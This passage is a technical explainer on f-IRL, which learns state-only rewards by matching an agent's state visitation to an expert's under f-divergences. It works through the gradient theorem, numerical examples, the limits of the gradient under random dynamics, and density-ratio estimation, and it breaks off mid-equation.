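# Learning reusable state-only rewards by matching state distributions under f-divergences

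## Background: learning a reward from the states an expert visits

Inverse reinforcement learning infers, from a record of an expert's behavior, a reward that would lead a learning agent to behave the same way. In the state-only form, the record lists the states, or situations, the expert visited but not the actions it took. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for this form that trains an agent on a provisional reward, compares how often the agent and the expert visit each state, corrects the reward, and repeats until these frequencies match as closely as they can.

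Suppose a laboratory has a four-legged robot that walks well across a room. Its position and leg angles were recorded at every moment, but the commands sent to its motors were not. The laboratory now wants another robot to walk the same way.

The robot's *state*, s, is its position and joint angles at one moment. Its *action*, a, is the set of torques its motors apply. *Learning from Observation*, a survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), makes the same distinction for a robot arm that a person guides by hand, with joint angles as state and joint torques as action. The *dynamics* p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state from the current state and action. They account for all the physical effects on the robot, including the weight of its legs and the grip of the floor. The robot chooses actions using a *policy* π(a | s), which gives the probability of each action in each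 state. One run of the robot produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T.

The quantity that matters most in what follows is the *state marginal*, the share of time steps a policy spends in each state, averaged over the episode:

$$\rho(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t(s)$$

Here ρ_t(s) is the probability of being in state s at step t. The sum starts at step 1 because the policy doesn't affect where the run begins. If the robot spends an average of 12 steps of a 30-step run in the doorway, the doorway's share is 0.4. For continuous positions, the marginal is a density instead of a list of shares. The expert's marginal is ρ_E and the agent's is ρ_θ, where θ is the reward's parameters.

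A marginal does not capture the order in which states are visited. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert that moves clockwise around a circle and an imitator that moves counterclockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so their marginals are identical even though they behave differently. This particular confusion disappears if the state includes velocity as well as position, because the two directions then count as different states.

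Not having the expert's motor commands makes plain copying harder, but learning without them removes the assumption that the expert and the imitator share the same action space and dynamics. Burnwal and colleagues point out that methods that copy actions depend on this assumption. A slow robot, for example, cannot reproduce a fast one's behavior by copying its commands. Even two robots of the same make can have different dynamics because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a heavier load or a slippery floor.

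### A policy or a reward

The laboratory could try to learn two things from its recording. The first is a policy, which is the aim of *imitation learning*. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, uses the record as worked examples to fit a function from state to action. It can't be used here because the actions are missing. Even with actions, a small mistake takes the robot into states the expert never visited, where the examples offer no guidance, and more mistakes follow. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, restate a known bound, under which a policy that errs at rate ε on the expert's own states can make an expected number of mistakes that grows as T²ε over T steps.

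Later imitation methods let the agent practise in the environment. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a classifier, called a *discriminator*, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. The discriminator's output is useful as a reward only during training. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) note in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that once the agent matches the expert, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, because it can no longer tell them apart. A new agent trained from scratch on that signal would learn nothing. A reward like this, which depends on the current policy, is called *non-stationary*.

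*Inverse reinforcement learning* produces a reward. Ni and colleagues seek a *stationary reward*, a fixed function from which a new policy will learn, from scratch, to behave like the expert. Their reward is also *state-only*, meaning that it is a function r(s) that assigns a number to each state and ignores both the action and the next state.

Learning a reward is useful even if the laboratory only wants a walking robot, because the robot's body can change. Suppose two of its four legs stop working. The old policy keeps sending torques that made sense for four legs, and the robot can no longer walk properly. The aim is still the same, so a reward that expresses it could train a new policy for the damaged body. Ni and colleagues tested this in simulation, using a set-up from Fu and colleagues. The expert is a four-legged "ant" that runs forward, and the learner is an ant with two legs disabled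 and shrunk, which has to find a quite different gait.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Stuart Russell with the argument for learning a reward rather than only a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while a reward compactly describes what the agent prefers and can be transferred to another agent. The survey also claims that such a change does not affect the reward's transferability at all, which is too strong because more than one reward can fit the same recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any expert. Less trivial rewards can also fit the same behaviour but may favour different actions for a damaged robot.

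### From a reward to behaviour

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning removes part of this ambiguity. The agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s_t) + \alpha\,H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\,\big]$$

H is the entropy of the action choice. With finitely many actions, it is zero when the policy always takes the same action and greatest when all actions are equally likely. The weight α is the *temperature*, and the policy that maximises the whole sum is the *soft-optimal policy*. Fu and colleagues set α to one. Some later papers use the inverse, η = 1/α, so a large η means little randomness.

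A single decision illustrates the effect of α. The robot is at a fork where it can go left to a state with reward 1 or right to a state with reward 0, after which the run ends. The soft-optimal policy chooses each side with probability proportional to exp(reward/α), so it goes left 99.3% of the time at α = 0.2, 73% at α = 1, and 55% at α = 5. Ni and colleagues used α = 1 in their reaching task and α = 0.2 for their simulated walkers.

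With the entropy term, each reward has exactly one optimal policy (setting aside states the robot cannot reach). A reward of zero therefore no longer makes every policy optimal, and its only optimal policy picks actions uniformly at random. The entropy term also makes the policy change gradually with the reward, so a small change in reward produces a small change in how often the robot at the fork goes left. Without it, the robot would switch from always going right to always going left as soon as the left-hand reward exceeded the right-hand one. The parameters θ determine a reward, which determines a soft-optimal policy, which in turn determines a state marginal ρ_θ. Because ρ_θ changes smoothly with θ, it is possible to improve the reward by following a gradient.

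A soft-optimal policy keeps some randomness at any finite reward, so it can approach but never exactly match an expert that always goes left.

### Measuring the mismatch

To correct the reward, the method needs a number for how far ρ_θ is from ρ_E. The *density ratio* compares them state by state:

$$u(s) = \frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)}$$

It is above 1 where the agent goes too seldom and below 1 where it goes too often. An *f-divergence* passes this ratio through a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages the result over the agent's states:

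$$D_f(\rho_E, \rho_\theta) = \int f\!\left(\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)}\right)\rho_\theta(s)\,ds$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two marginals coincide. The expert's marginal always comes first here. Sun and van der Schaar use the same order when they describe methods that match state-action visits, and they cite Ni and colleagues for the case where only state visits are available. Different choices of f give different divergences, and Ni and colleagues use three: the forward and reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences and the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence.

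| Divergence | f(u) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | KL(expert, agent): the average of log(ρ_E/ρ_θ) over the expert's states |
| Reverse KL | −log u | KL(agent, expert): the average of log(ρ_θ/ρ_E) over the agent's states |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½[u log u − (1+u) log((1+u)/2)] | the average KL of expert and agent from their half-and-half mixture |

Ni and colleagues leave out the factor ½ in the last row, so their Jensen-Shannon values are twice the ones here. This doesn't change where the minimum is.

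Now cut the room into two states, the near half and the far half, and say the expert spends 90% of its steps in the far half. Agent A divides its time equally. Agent B stays in the far half for all but one step in ten thousand. With natural logarithms the numbers are:

| | Far half: share, u | Near half: share, u | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5, 1.8 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.102 |
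| Agent B | 0.9999, 0.90 | 0.0001, 1000 | 0.596 | 0.105 | 0.036 |

Agent A's ratios mean that it should visit the far half 1.8 times as often as it does, and the near half a fifth as often. Agent B visits the far half about as often as it should, but it visits the near half a thousand times too rarely. The better imitator depends on the divergence. Under forward KL it is A, because the expert spends a tenth of its time in the near half and B is almost never there. Under reverse KL it is B, because the average is over B's own steps, and hardly any of them fall where the ratio is bad. In this example, B is also better under Jensen-Shannon.

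### Two ways to describe the expert

The formula needs the expert's state marginal, ρ_E, but not an actual expert. There are two ways to supply ρ_E. The first is to use the laboratory's recording, a set of states that the method treats as samples from ρ_E.

The second is to write the density by hand. For a robot that should reach a goal, Ni and colleagues suggest a Gaussian centred on the goal. For exploration, they suggest a uniform density over the whole space, which they used in a simulated room where a point-like agent starts in a corner. They argue that where safety matters, it may be easier to specify that the expert never enters certain states than to tune a penalty for entering them.

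The density can also cover only part of the state. In Ni and colleagues' reaching task, the state of a simulated two-joint arm consists of eight numbers, but the density they wrote covers only the fingertip's horizontal and vertical position. The learner determines the rest of the arm's movement.

A hand-written density may be impossible for any policy to match, a risk that a recording from an identical robot avoids. An expert marginal is *realizable* if some reward in the chosen class can reproduce it exactly. The Gaussian in the single-goal reaching task is not realizable. Its centre is 0.21 units from the base, which is the arm's full reach, and its standard deviation is 0.05, so more than half of its mass lies where the fingertip cannot go. A uniform density over a room has a milder version of this problem, because an agent that starts in a corner has to cross the nearby floor before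 it can reach the rest. Even a recording proves only that some policy produced the marginal, not that a state-only reward will lead a soft-optimal policy to it.

### What is in dispute

If the agent can match the expert exactly, all three divergences reach zero at the same marginal, so the choice of divergence can affect only how quickly or reliably training gets there. If it cannot, as with the arm, minimising different divergences can lead to different marginals. Forward KL is usually described as *mode-covering*, meaning that it spreads the agent over all the regions the expert favours, and reverse KL as *mode-seeking*, meaning that it concentrates the agent on some of them.

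The reason to learn a reward is that it should still work when the dynamics change, but researchers are much less sure that it does than Russell's argument suggests. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the point that many rewards correspond to the same optimal policy, so it is unclear whether the one a method finds will work elsewhere. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that demonstrations under a single set of dynamics only partly determine the reward, even with entropy in the objective. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, still call reward transfer unreliable when a robot meets new combinations of dynamics and goals. Ni and colleagues, by contrast, claim that if the expert's true reward depends only on the state,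 their reward equals it up to a constant and so works under any dynamics.

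## The gradient of the divergence with respect to the reward

To improve a reward by gradient descent, one has to know how the mismatch between agent and expert changes when each reward parameter changes a little. Ni and colleagues give a formula for this, their Theorem 4.1, which Gupta (2021), in *Adaptive and Efficient Models for Intent Recognition*, a thesis by one of their co-authors, calls the main theoretical result of the work. Write L_f(θ) for the divergence D_f(ρ_E, ρ_θ) as a function of the reward parameters. Then

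$$\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}_\tau\big(M(\tau),\,G(\tau)\big)}{\alpha T},\qquad M(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_f\big(u(s_t)\big),\qquad G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)$$

with h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u).

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Here the two quantities are M, the total of h_f along a trajectory τ, and G, the total of the reward's derivatives along τ. The averages are over the trajectories of the soft-optimal agent.

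### How the divergence responds to the agent's density

Suppose the agent starts to spend slightly more time in state s. The divergence integrates f(u)·ρ_θ over states, where u = ρ_E/ρ_θ. At s, the factor ρ_θ grows, which contributes f(u) to the derivative, and the ratio u falls, which contributes −u f′(u). These sum to h_f(u).

The two-halves room from the previous section provides a check. Agent A's ratios there are 1.8 (far) and 0.2 (near). For forward KL, h_f(u) = −u, so moving one percentage point of the agent's time from near to far should change the divergence by about 0.01 × (−1.8 + 0.2) = −0.016. Calculated directly, the divergence falls from 0.368 to 0.352.

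Time added in one state must come from another, so only differences in h_f between states matter. Because f is convex, h_f decreases as u grows (its derivative is −u f″(u)). Moving a small enough amount of time from a state with a low ratio to one with a high ratio therefore never increases the divergence.

### How the agent's density responds to the reward

The agent's density depends on the reward through its trajectories. Ni and colleagues start from the claim that the soft-optimal agent produces trajectory τ with probability

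$$\rho_\theta(\tau)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p(\tau)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_\theta(s_t)\right),\qquad p(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of start states, p(τ) is the contribution of the start state and the dynamics, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. When two routes have the same p(τ), this is the rule for the robot at the fork, except that it uses each route's total reward instead of a single state's reward.

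Ni and colleagues differentiate the marginal with the quotient rule. Taking the logarithm first is shorter. The dynamics term p(τ) doesn't contain θ, and the derivative of log Z is the average of the reward derivatives over the agent's trajectories, divided by α. This leaves

$$\nabla_\theta\log\rho_\theta(\tau)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s'_t)\right)$$

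In words, a parameter change makes a trajectory more likely if it raises that trajectory's total reward by more than the average. Now let η_τ(s) be the number of visits to s during τ. The state marginal is the average of η_τ(s) divided by T, so its derivative is

$$\nabla_\theta\rho_\theta(s)=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_\tau\!\left(\eta_\tau(s),\ \sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\right)$$

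If the reward is a table with one adjustable number per state, the second total is the number of visits to the state whose reward changes. Raising the reward at one state therefore increases visits to another if runs that visit the first more than usual also visit the second more than usual. For example, raising the reward beyond the doorway makes the robot go through the doorway more often.

### Combining the two

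By the chain rule, the change in the divergence is the sum over states of h_f(u(s)) times the change in ρ_θ(s). Multiplying h_f(u(s)) by the number of visits to s and summing over states gives the total of h_f along the trajectory, which leads to Theorem 4.1.

To apply the formula, the learner runs the agent many times and computes two totals for each run. The total of h_f measures how far the run went through states that the agent already visits too often. The total of ∇r measures how much increasing a given parameter would raise the run's reward. If the two totals tend to be high in the same runs, increasing the parameter would encourage the agent to keep visiting those states, so gradient descent lowers it. The formula doesn't require a derivative of the dynamics, but it does require the density ratio at every state visited, which the learner usually has to estimate.

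The update to a state's reward also depends on the other states visited in the same run. Suppose the agent already visits the doorway as often as it should but rarely goes on to the far half. Runs that spend more time in the doorway also spend more time in the far half, where h_f is low, so a descent step can raise the reward at the doorway as well.

Ni and colleagues explain their formula by saying that descent raises the reward of trajectories with a higher sum of density ratios, which is accurate only for forward KL. For example, one two-step trajectory might visit states with ratios 3 and 0.1, while another visits two states with ratio 1.5. The first has the higher sum, 3.1 against 3.0, so it scores slightly higher under forward KL. Reverse KL sums the logarithms of the ratios instead, which gives −1.20 for the first and 0.81 for the second, so the second scores clearly higher.

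When the marginals match, u is 1 everywhere, every trajectory has the same total of h_f, and the gradient is zero. With a table reward, the gradient is zero whenever all possible trajectories have equal totals of h_f. In runs of several steps, this can happen even when the marginals don't match, if the expert's marginal is not realizable.

### The three versions of h_f

Only h_f changes from one divergence to another. The last two columns of the table below show h_f relative to its value at u = 1, for a state the agent visits ten times too often and for one it visits ten times too rarely.

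| Divergence | h_f(u) | Relative value at u = 0.1 | Relative value at u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −u | 0.90 | −9.00 |
| Reverse KL | 1 − log u | 2.30 | −2.30 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −log(1+u) | 0.60 | −1.70 |

The Jensen-Shannon entry uses Ni and colleagues' doubled scale, so halving it gives the value for the average KL. Strictly, their f yields log 2 − log(1+u), but they omit the log 2.

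Forward KL is most sensitive to states that the agent neglects. In states the expert never visits, the relative value cannot exceed 1 under forward KL, however often the agent visits them, but it has no upper limit under reverse KL.

The log 2 can be dropped because adding a constant c to h_f doesn't change the covariance. It adds cT to the total of every trajectory, and subtracting the average removes it. This requires all trajectories to have the same length T, as Ni and colleagues assume.

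The same cancellation lets reverse KL work with an *unnormalised* expert density, meaning one that is correct only up to an unknown factor. For reverse KL,

$$h_f=1-\log\rho_E(s)+\log\rho_\theta(s)$$

Under reverse KL, if the specified density is k times the true one, the error is −log k at every state, and this constant disappears from the gradient. A designer can therefore score the fingertip positions of a robot arm by minus the squared distance to the goal, suitably scaled, without normalizing the corresponding densities over the region the arm can reach. Ni and colleagues present this as a special property of reverse KL, and reverse KL is the only one of the three divergences for which the gradient stays exactly the same. Under forward KL, k multiplies the whole gradient, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. Jensen-Shannon is more sensitive because k appears inside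 log(1 + ku) and changes the relative weight of different states.

The rest of the formula also stays the same for other measures of mismatch. Total variation distance uses f(u) = |u − 1|/2, for which h_f is ½ where the agent goes more often than the expert and −½ where it goes less often, however large the difference. At u = 1, where f has a kink, Ni and colleagues choose one of the possible slopes. They also extend the result to integral probability metrics, a family that includes the Wasserstein distance. These metrics use a *critic*, a function that scores states and is chosen to maximize the difference between the expert's average score and the agent's. The negative of the critic's score replaces h_f.

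### A one-step example

Suppose an agent makes a single move to one of three states, with α = 1 and a separate reward for each state. All rewards start at zero, so the agent visits each state a third of the time. The expert visits them 45%, 10% and 45% of the time, so the expert-to-agent density ratios are 1.35, 0.30 and 1.35.

When an episode lasts one step and the reward is a table with one value per state, the gradient for a state is the probability that the agent visits it times the difference between h_f at that state and the average h_f. For forward KL, the gradient for the first state is ⅓ × (−1.35 + 1) = −0.117, and the gradient for the third state is the same.

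| Divergence | Gradient, first state | Gradient, middle state | Agent's shares after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −0.117 | 0.233 | 0.37, 0.26, 0.37 |
| Reverse KL | −0.167 | 0.334 | 0.38, 0.23, 0.38 |
| Jensen-Shannon | −0.066 | 0.132 | 0.35, 0.29, 0.35 |

Descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the outer rewards and lowers the middle one under all three divergences. An exact match requires the outer rewards to exceed the middle one by log 4.5 = 1.50. The first step produces a gap of 0.35 under forward KL, 0.50 under reverse KL and 0.20 under Jensen-Shannon (0.10 on the average-KL scale). These gaps are little help in judging which divergence is better, since a different step size would change them.

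The gradients for the three states add up to zero in every row because raising all the rewards by the same amount doesn't change the agent's behaviour. The gradient therefore cannot determine the overall level of the reward.

The gradients have the same direction because the example is symmetric. If the expert's shares are changed to 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, the third state has a ratio of 0.9, so the agent goes there slightly too often. Forward KL has a gradient of 0.033 for this state and lowers its reward, while reverse KL has a gradient of −0.045 and raises it. Jensen-Shannon leaves the reward almost unchanged.

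Reverse KL raises the third state's reward even though the agent already visits that state too much, and this is the better step in the long run. The final rewards must differ by the same amounts as the logarithms of the expert's shares, which puts the third state's reward 0.135 above the average of the three. Descent on forward KL first lowers this reward and later has to raise it. Whether a reward rises on a given step therefore depends on how h_f at that state compares with its average, not just on whether u is above or below 1.

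### Where the formula is exact

Ni and colleagues call their gradient "exact". The algebra is sound, but it relies on the exponential form for trajectory probabilities, which holds only under conditions their theorem does not state. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove this form for a fixed start state and deterministic dynamics, where each action in a given state always has the same result.

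Their proof uses *soft values*. Adapted to a reward that the agent receives on reaching a state, these are

$$Q_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s')+V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\alpha\log\sum_a\exp\frac{Q_t(s,a)}{\alpha}$$

with V_T = 0. Q is the value of an action, including the entropy bonus still to come, and V is a smoothed maximum over actions. The soft-optimal policy chooses action a with probability exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/α). For continuous actions such as motor torques, the sum becomes an integral, as in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026).

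Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives exp((Σr − V₀(s₀))/α). This is because, with deterministic dynamics, Q_t(s_t, a_t) equals r(s_{t+1}) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}), so the V terms from consecutive steps cancel. With a fixed start, V₀(s₀) is the same for every trajectory and acts as the normaliser, which gives the exponential form.

With random dynamics, Q_t contains the *expected* value of the next state, while the trajectory contains the state that actually came up, so the terms no longer cancel. Let δ_t be the luck of step t, meaning the value of the outcome that occurred minus the value expected when the agent chose its action. The correct probability is

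$$\rho_\theta(\tau)=p(\tau)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t)-V_0(s_0)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\delta_t\Big]\right)$$

The exponential form does not account for chance, so it gives too much probability to lucky trajectories, as if the agent could choose how random events turn out.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Action a always leads to state A, while action b leads to B or C with equal probability. The reward is 2 at B and 0 elsewhere, so the expected reward is 1 for b and 0 for a. At α = 1, the soft-optimal agent therefore chooses b with probability 0.73 and reaches B and C with probability about 0.37 each.

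| Temperature | Exponential form: A, B, C | Soft-optimal policy: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| α = 5 | 0.45, 0.33, 0.22 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 |
| α = 1 | 0.19, 0.71, 0.10 | 0.27, 0.37, 0.37 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.50, 0.50 |

No policy can produce the middle column, because B and C must occur equally often. The error grows as the temperature falls.

Gleave and Toyer give this same form, with the transition probabilities multiplied in, and warn that it may not produce appropriate behaviour when the dynamics are random. Once the transition probabilities move inside the exponential, the penalty for an unlikely outcome is only the negative logarithm of its probability. In the example at α = 1, B has a penalty of log 2 = 0.69 and a reward of 2. Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with a case simplified from Brian Ziebart's thesis, in which the agent can take a long, certain path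 to a goal or a shortcut that may land it in a low-reward state.

The remedy in that literature is *causal* entropy, where each action depends only on past states and not on the rest of the trajectory, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. The maximum-entropy objective that defines the soft-optimal policy already has this property, so the fault is in the exponential formula for its solution.

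A random start state causes a similar problem even with deterministic dynamics. Suppose the robot starts in room X or room Y with equal probability, cannot leave, and collects a total reward of 2 in X and 0 in Y. At α = 1, the exponential form gives an 88% probability that the robot is in X, but the true probability is 50% under any policy. Computing the covariance separately for each start state and then averaging would remove this error.

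How much this matters depends on the task. Ni and colleagues ran their experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that always computes the same next state from the same state and torques. Its standard walking tasks vary the starting pose only slightly, so the formula should be a close approximation there. It may be less accurate for a real robot on a slippery floor, where the same state and torques can lead to different next states.

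### A gradient for random dynamics

A gradient that is correct for any dynamics is simple to write down but takes more work to compute. The derivation below is this report's own combination of published results, not a theorem of Ni and colleagues.

The probability of a trajectory is always the product of the start probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the last of these depend on θ. The derivative of log ρ_θ(τ) is therefore the sum of the derivatives of log π_θ, with no need for the exponential form. Putting this into the same chain rule gives

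$$\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\,\mathrm{cov}_{\tau}\!\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_f\big(u(s_t)\big),\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)$$

where, for the soft-optimal policy,

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\big(\nabla_\theta Q_t(s_t,a_t)-\nabla_\theta V_t(s_t)\big)$$

Gleave and Toyer derive the gradient of V. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou et al., 2025) derives the gradients of both Q and V. Each is an expected sum of future reward gradients, with the first action given for Q and drawn from the policy for V. Increasing a reward parameter makes an action more likely if it raises the expected reward after that action by more than it raises the average for that state. With deterministic dynamics and a fixed start, these terms sum over a trajectory to its total reward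 gradient minus a constant, all divided by α, and the formula reduces to Theorem 4.1.

*Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2024) derives the gradient of the soft-optimal policy in matrix form for finite state and action sets, including when transitions are random. Its framework minimises an outer objective that depends on the soft-optimal policy for an adjustable reward. A divergence between state marginals is one such objective, so computing its general gradient belongs to a known class of problems.

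In the example with A, B and C at α = 1, raising the reward at B by a small amount ε makes the agent more likely to choose action b, so the shares of B and C *both* rise by 0.049ε. Ni and colleagues' algorithm applies Theorem 4.1 to runs of the trained agent, in which the shares of A, B and C are 0.27, 0.37 and 0.37. The theorem then correctly predicts that A's share falls by 0.098ε, but wrongly predicts that B's rises by 0.232ε and C's falls by 0.134ε.

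If the expert acted under the same dynamics, the ratios at B and C are equal and the two errors cancel. With a hand-written target, they may not. Suppose the target gives A the same share as the agent does, but gives B 0.10 and C 0.63. Under forward KL the agent is already as close as any policy can get, so the correct gradient is zero. The gradient in Theorem 4.1 still lowers the reward at B and raises the reward at C, each by 0.27 for a step of size 1. The agent's choice depends only on the average of those two rewards, so its behaviour stays the same. Each later step then repeats the same update, and the rewards drift without limit.

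At a perfect match, h_f is constant and both formulas give zero, so the error doesn't push the agent away. The error can still change the path to a match and, if no match exists, the reward that training produces.

Theorem 4.1 has the advantage of simplicity, since it needs only the reward's derivatives at the states the agent visited, which are directly available from a neural network. The general version also needs the agent's actions and estimates of future reward gradients for each action, but it still needs no expert actions.

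## Estimating the density ratio and training the reward

To use Theorem 4.1, a learner needs a soft-optimal policy for the current reward and the density ratio u at every state that this policy visits. Algorithm 1 of Ni and colleagues approximates both. It starts from an untrained reward network and repeats these steps, here called a round:

1. Train a policy on the current reward with soft actor-critic (SAC), a maximum-entropy method that fits one network to the soft values Q and another, the policy, that prefers actions with high Q but stays partly random.
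2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Estimate u at the states in those trajectories.
4. Add up h_f(u) and the reward derivatives along each trajectory, and compute the covariance of the two totals.
5. Divide by αT and move the reward parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

The output is the final reward and policy. Step 3 depends on whether the laboratory has a formula for the expert's density or a recording of the expert.

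### With a given density

If ρ_E is a formula, only the agent's density is missing. A *kernel density estimate* builds it by placing a small bump on each sampled state and averaging the bumps:

$$\hat\rho_\theta(x)=\frac{1}{N b^d}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{b}\right)$$

Here N is the number of samples, d the number of dimensions, K the shape of the bump and b its width, or bandwidth. In each round of the reaching task, Ni and colleagues ran the agent for 1,000 trajectories of 30 steps and fitted the estimate to the resulting 30,000 fingertip positions. Their bump falls to zero at a distance of b = 0.02.

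This works because the fingertip moves in two dimensions. The arm's reach is a disc of radius 0.21, which has about 110 times the area of one bump. If the positions were spread evenly, around 270 of them would fall under each bump. With eight independent coordinates of the same range, the ratio would be 148 million, and only one state in 5,000 would have a neighbour within the bandwidth. Every sampled state would then get the same estimated density, the height of its own bump. The estimate of u would depend only on ρ_E, and the learner would keep pushing the agent towards the peak of the target, however much time the agent already spent there.

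Even in two dimensions, the estimate is poor at the edge of the reachable area, because part of each bump there covers places where no samples can fall. If the true density is level near the edge, the estimate at the edge is about half the true value, which makes u about twice as large as it should be. In the single-goal reaching task, the centre of the target lies exactly on that edge.

### With recorded states

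If the laboratory has a recording, the learner can train a classifier D(s) to estimate the probability that a state came from the expert rather than the agent. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_E}[\log D(s)]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\theta}[\log(1-D(s))]$$

A sufficiently flexible classifier can choose D separately at each state. The contribution of state s is ρ_E log D + ρ_θ log(1 − D), and its derivative with respect to D is ρ_E/D − ρ_θ/(1 − D). Setting this to zero gives

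$$D^*(s)=\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_E(s)+\rho_\theta(s)},\qquad \frac{D^*(s)}{1-D^*(s)}=\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\theta(s)}=u(s)$$

For Agent A in the two-halves room, D* is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64 in the far half, and 0.64/0.36 recovers the density ratio of 1.8 without requiring us to know either density. However, the two sets of states must have equal total weight. If a programmer pools n_E expert states with n_θ agent states and averages over the pool, the ratio is wrong by the constant factor n_E/n_θ. This has the same effect as an unnormalised density, so it is harmless under reverse KL but not under Jensen-Shannon.

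In terms of the classifier's output D, h_f is −D/(1 − D) for forward KL, 1 − log(D/(1 − D)) for reverse KL and log(1 − D) for Jensen-Shannon. Forward KL therefore magnifies errors where D is near 1. If D should be 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.995, the estimate of u rises from 99 to 199, and h_f is off by 100. For the other two divergences, h_f is off by about 0.7.

A classifier works better than a kernel estimate in high dimensions, but it can fail when there are few expert states. Ni and colleagues trained on as little as one expert trajectory. A large network can memorise those states and give a low D to everything else, including states between the recorded ones that the expert would have visited on another run. An agent that imitates well can then receive a low ratio because its states don't exactly match the recorded ones.

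In the worst case, the classifier separates the two sets perfectly. The objective then has no maximum, because moving D closer to 1 on the expert's states and closer to 0 on the agent's always increases it. The values of D depend on when training stops and on any limit on the classifier's output, not on the densities. Theorem 4.1 uses h_f only at the agent's states, where D is now almost 0. Under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon, h_f is almost 0 at all of these states, so every trajectory has nearly the same total and the covariance nearly vanishes. Under reverse KL, h_f still varies, but it mostly reflects the classifier's confidence.

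### When agent and expert are far apart

Part of the problem would remain even with a perfect density ratio. Agent B in the two-halves room spends one step in ten thousand in the near half, where the expert spends a tenth of its time. In ten runs of 30 steps, the chance that Agent B enters the near half is at most 3%. If it never does, all ten runs have the same total of h_f, and the estimated gradient is exactly zero under every divergence.

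Ni and colleagues report that on tasks with many state dimensions, the exact gradient gives little guidance while the agent is far from the expert, which makes learning slow. When they have expert trajectories, they therefore take the covariance over an equal mixture of both sets:

$$\tilde\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)=\frac{1}{\alpha T}\,\mathrm{cov}_{\tau\sim\frac12(\rho_\theta(\tau)+\rho_E(\tau))}\big(M(\tau),\,G(\tau)\big)$$

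M and G are the same totals as before. In the locomotion experiments, each estimate used 10 agent trajectories and 10 expert trajectories, drawn with replacement from the recording.

The change is large. The table below gives the gradient for the far half's reward, which should decrease. It treats each visit by Agent B as a one-step run, with α = 1.

| Divergence | Exact gradient | Mixture gradient |
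|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.100 | 47.5 |
| Reverse KL | 0.0007 | 0.33 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0006 | 0.30 |

The direction is right in every row, but the mixture gradient is 475 times as long. The mixture formula lacks the importance weights that guided cost learning, the earlier method that inspired the change, uses to correct for the altered sampling. Those weights reduce the influence of trajectories that the agent would rarely produce. Ni and colleagues themselves criticise two related methods for using approximate importance weights.

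Splitting the covariance shows what the expert trajectories contribute. With bars for averages over each set,

$$\mathrm{cov}_{\mathrm{mix}}=\tfrac12\mathrm{cov}_\theta+\tfrac12\mathrm{cov}_E+\tfrac14\big(\bar M_E-\bar M_\theta\big)\big(\bar G_E-\bar G_\theta\big)$$

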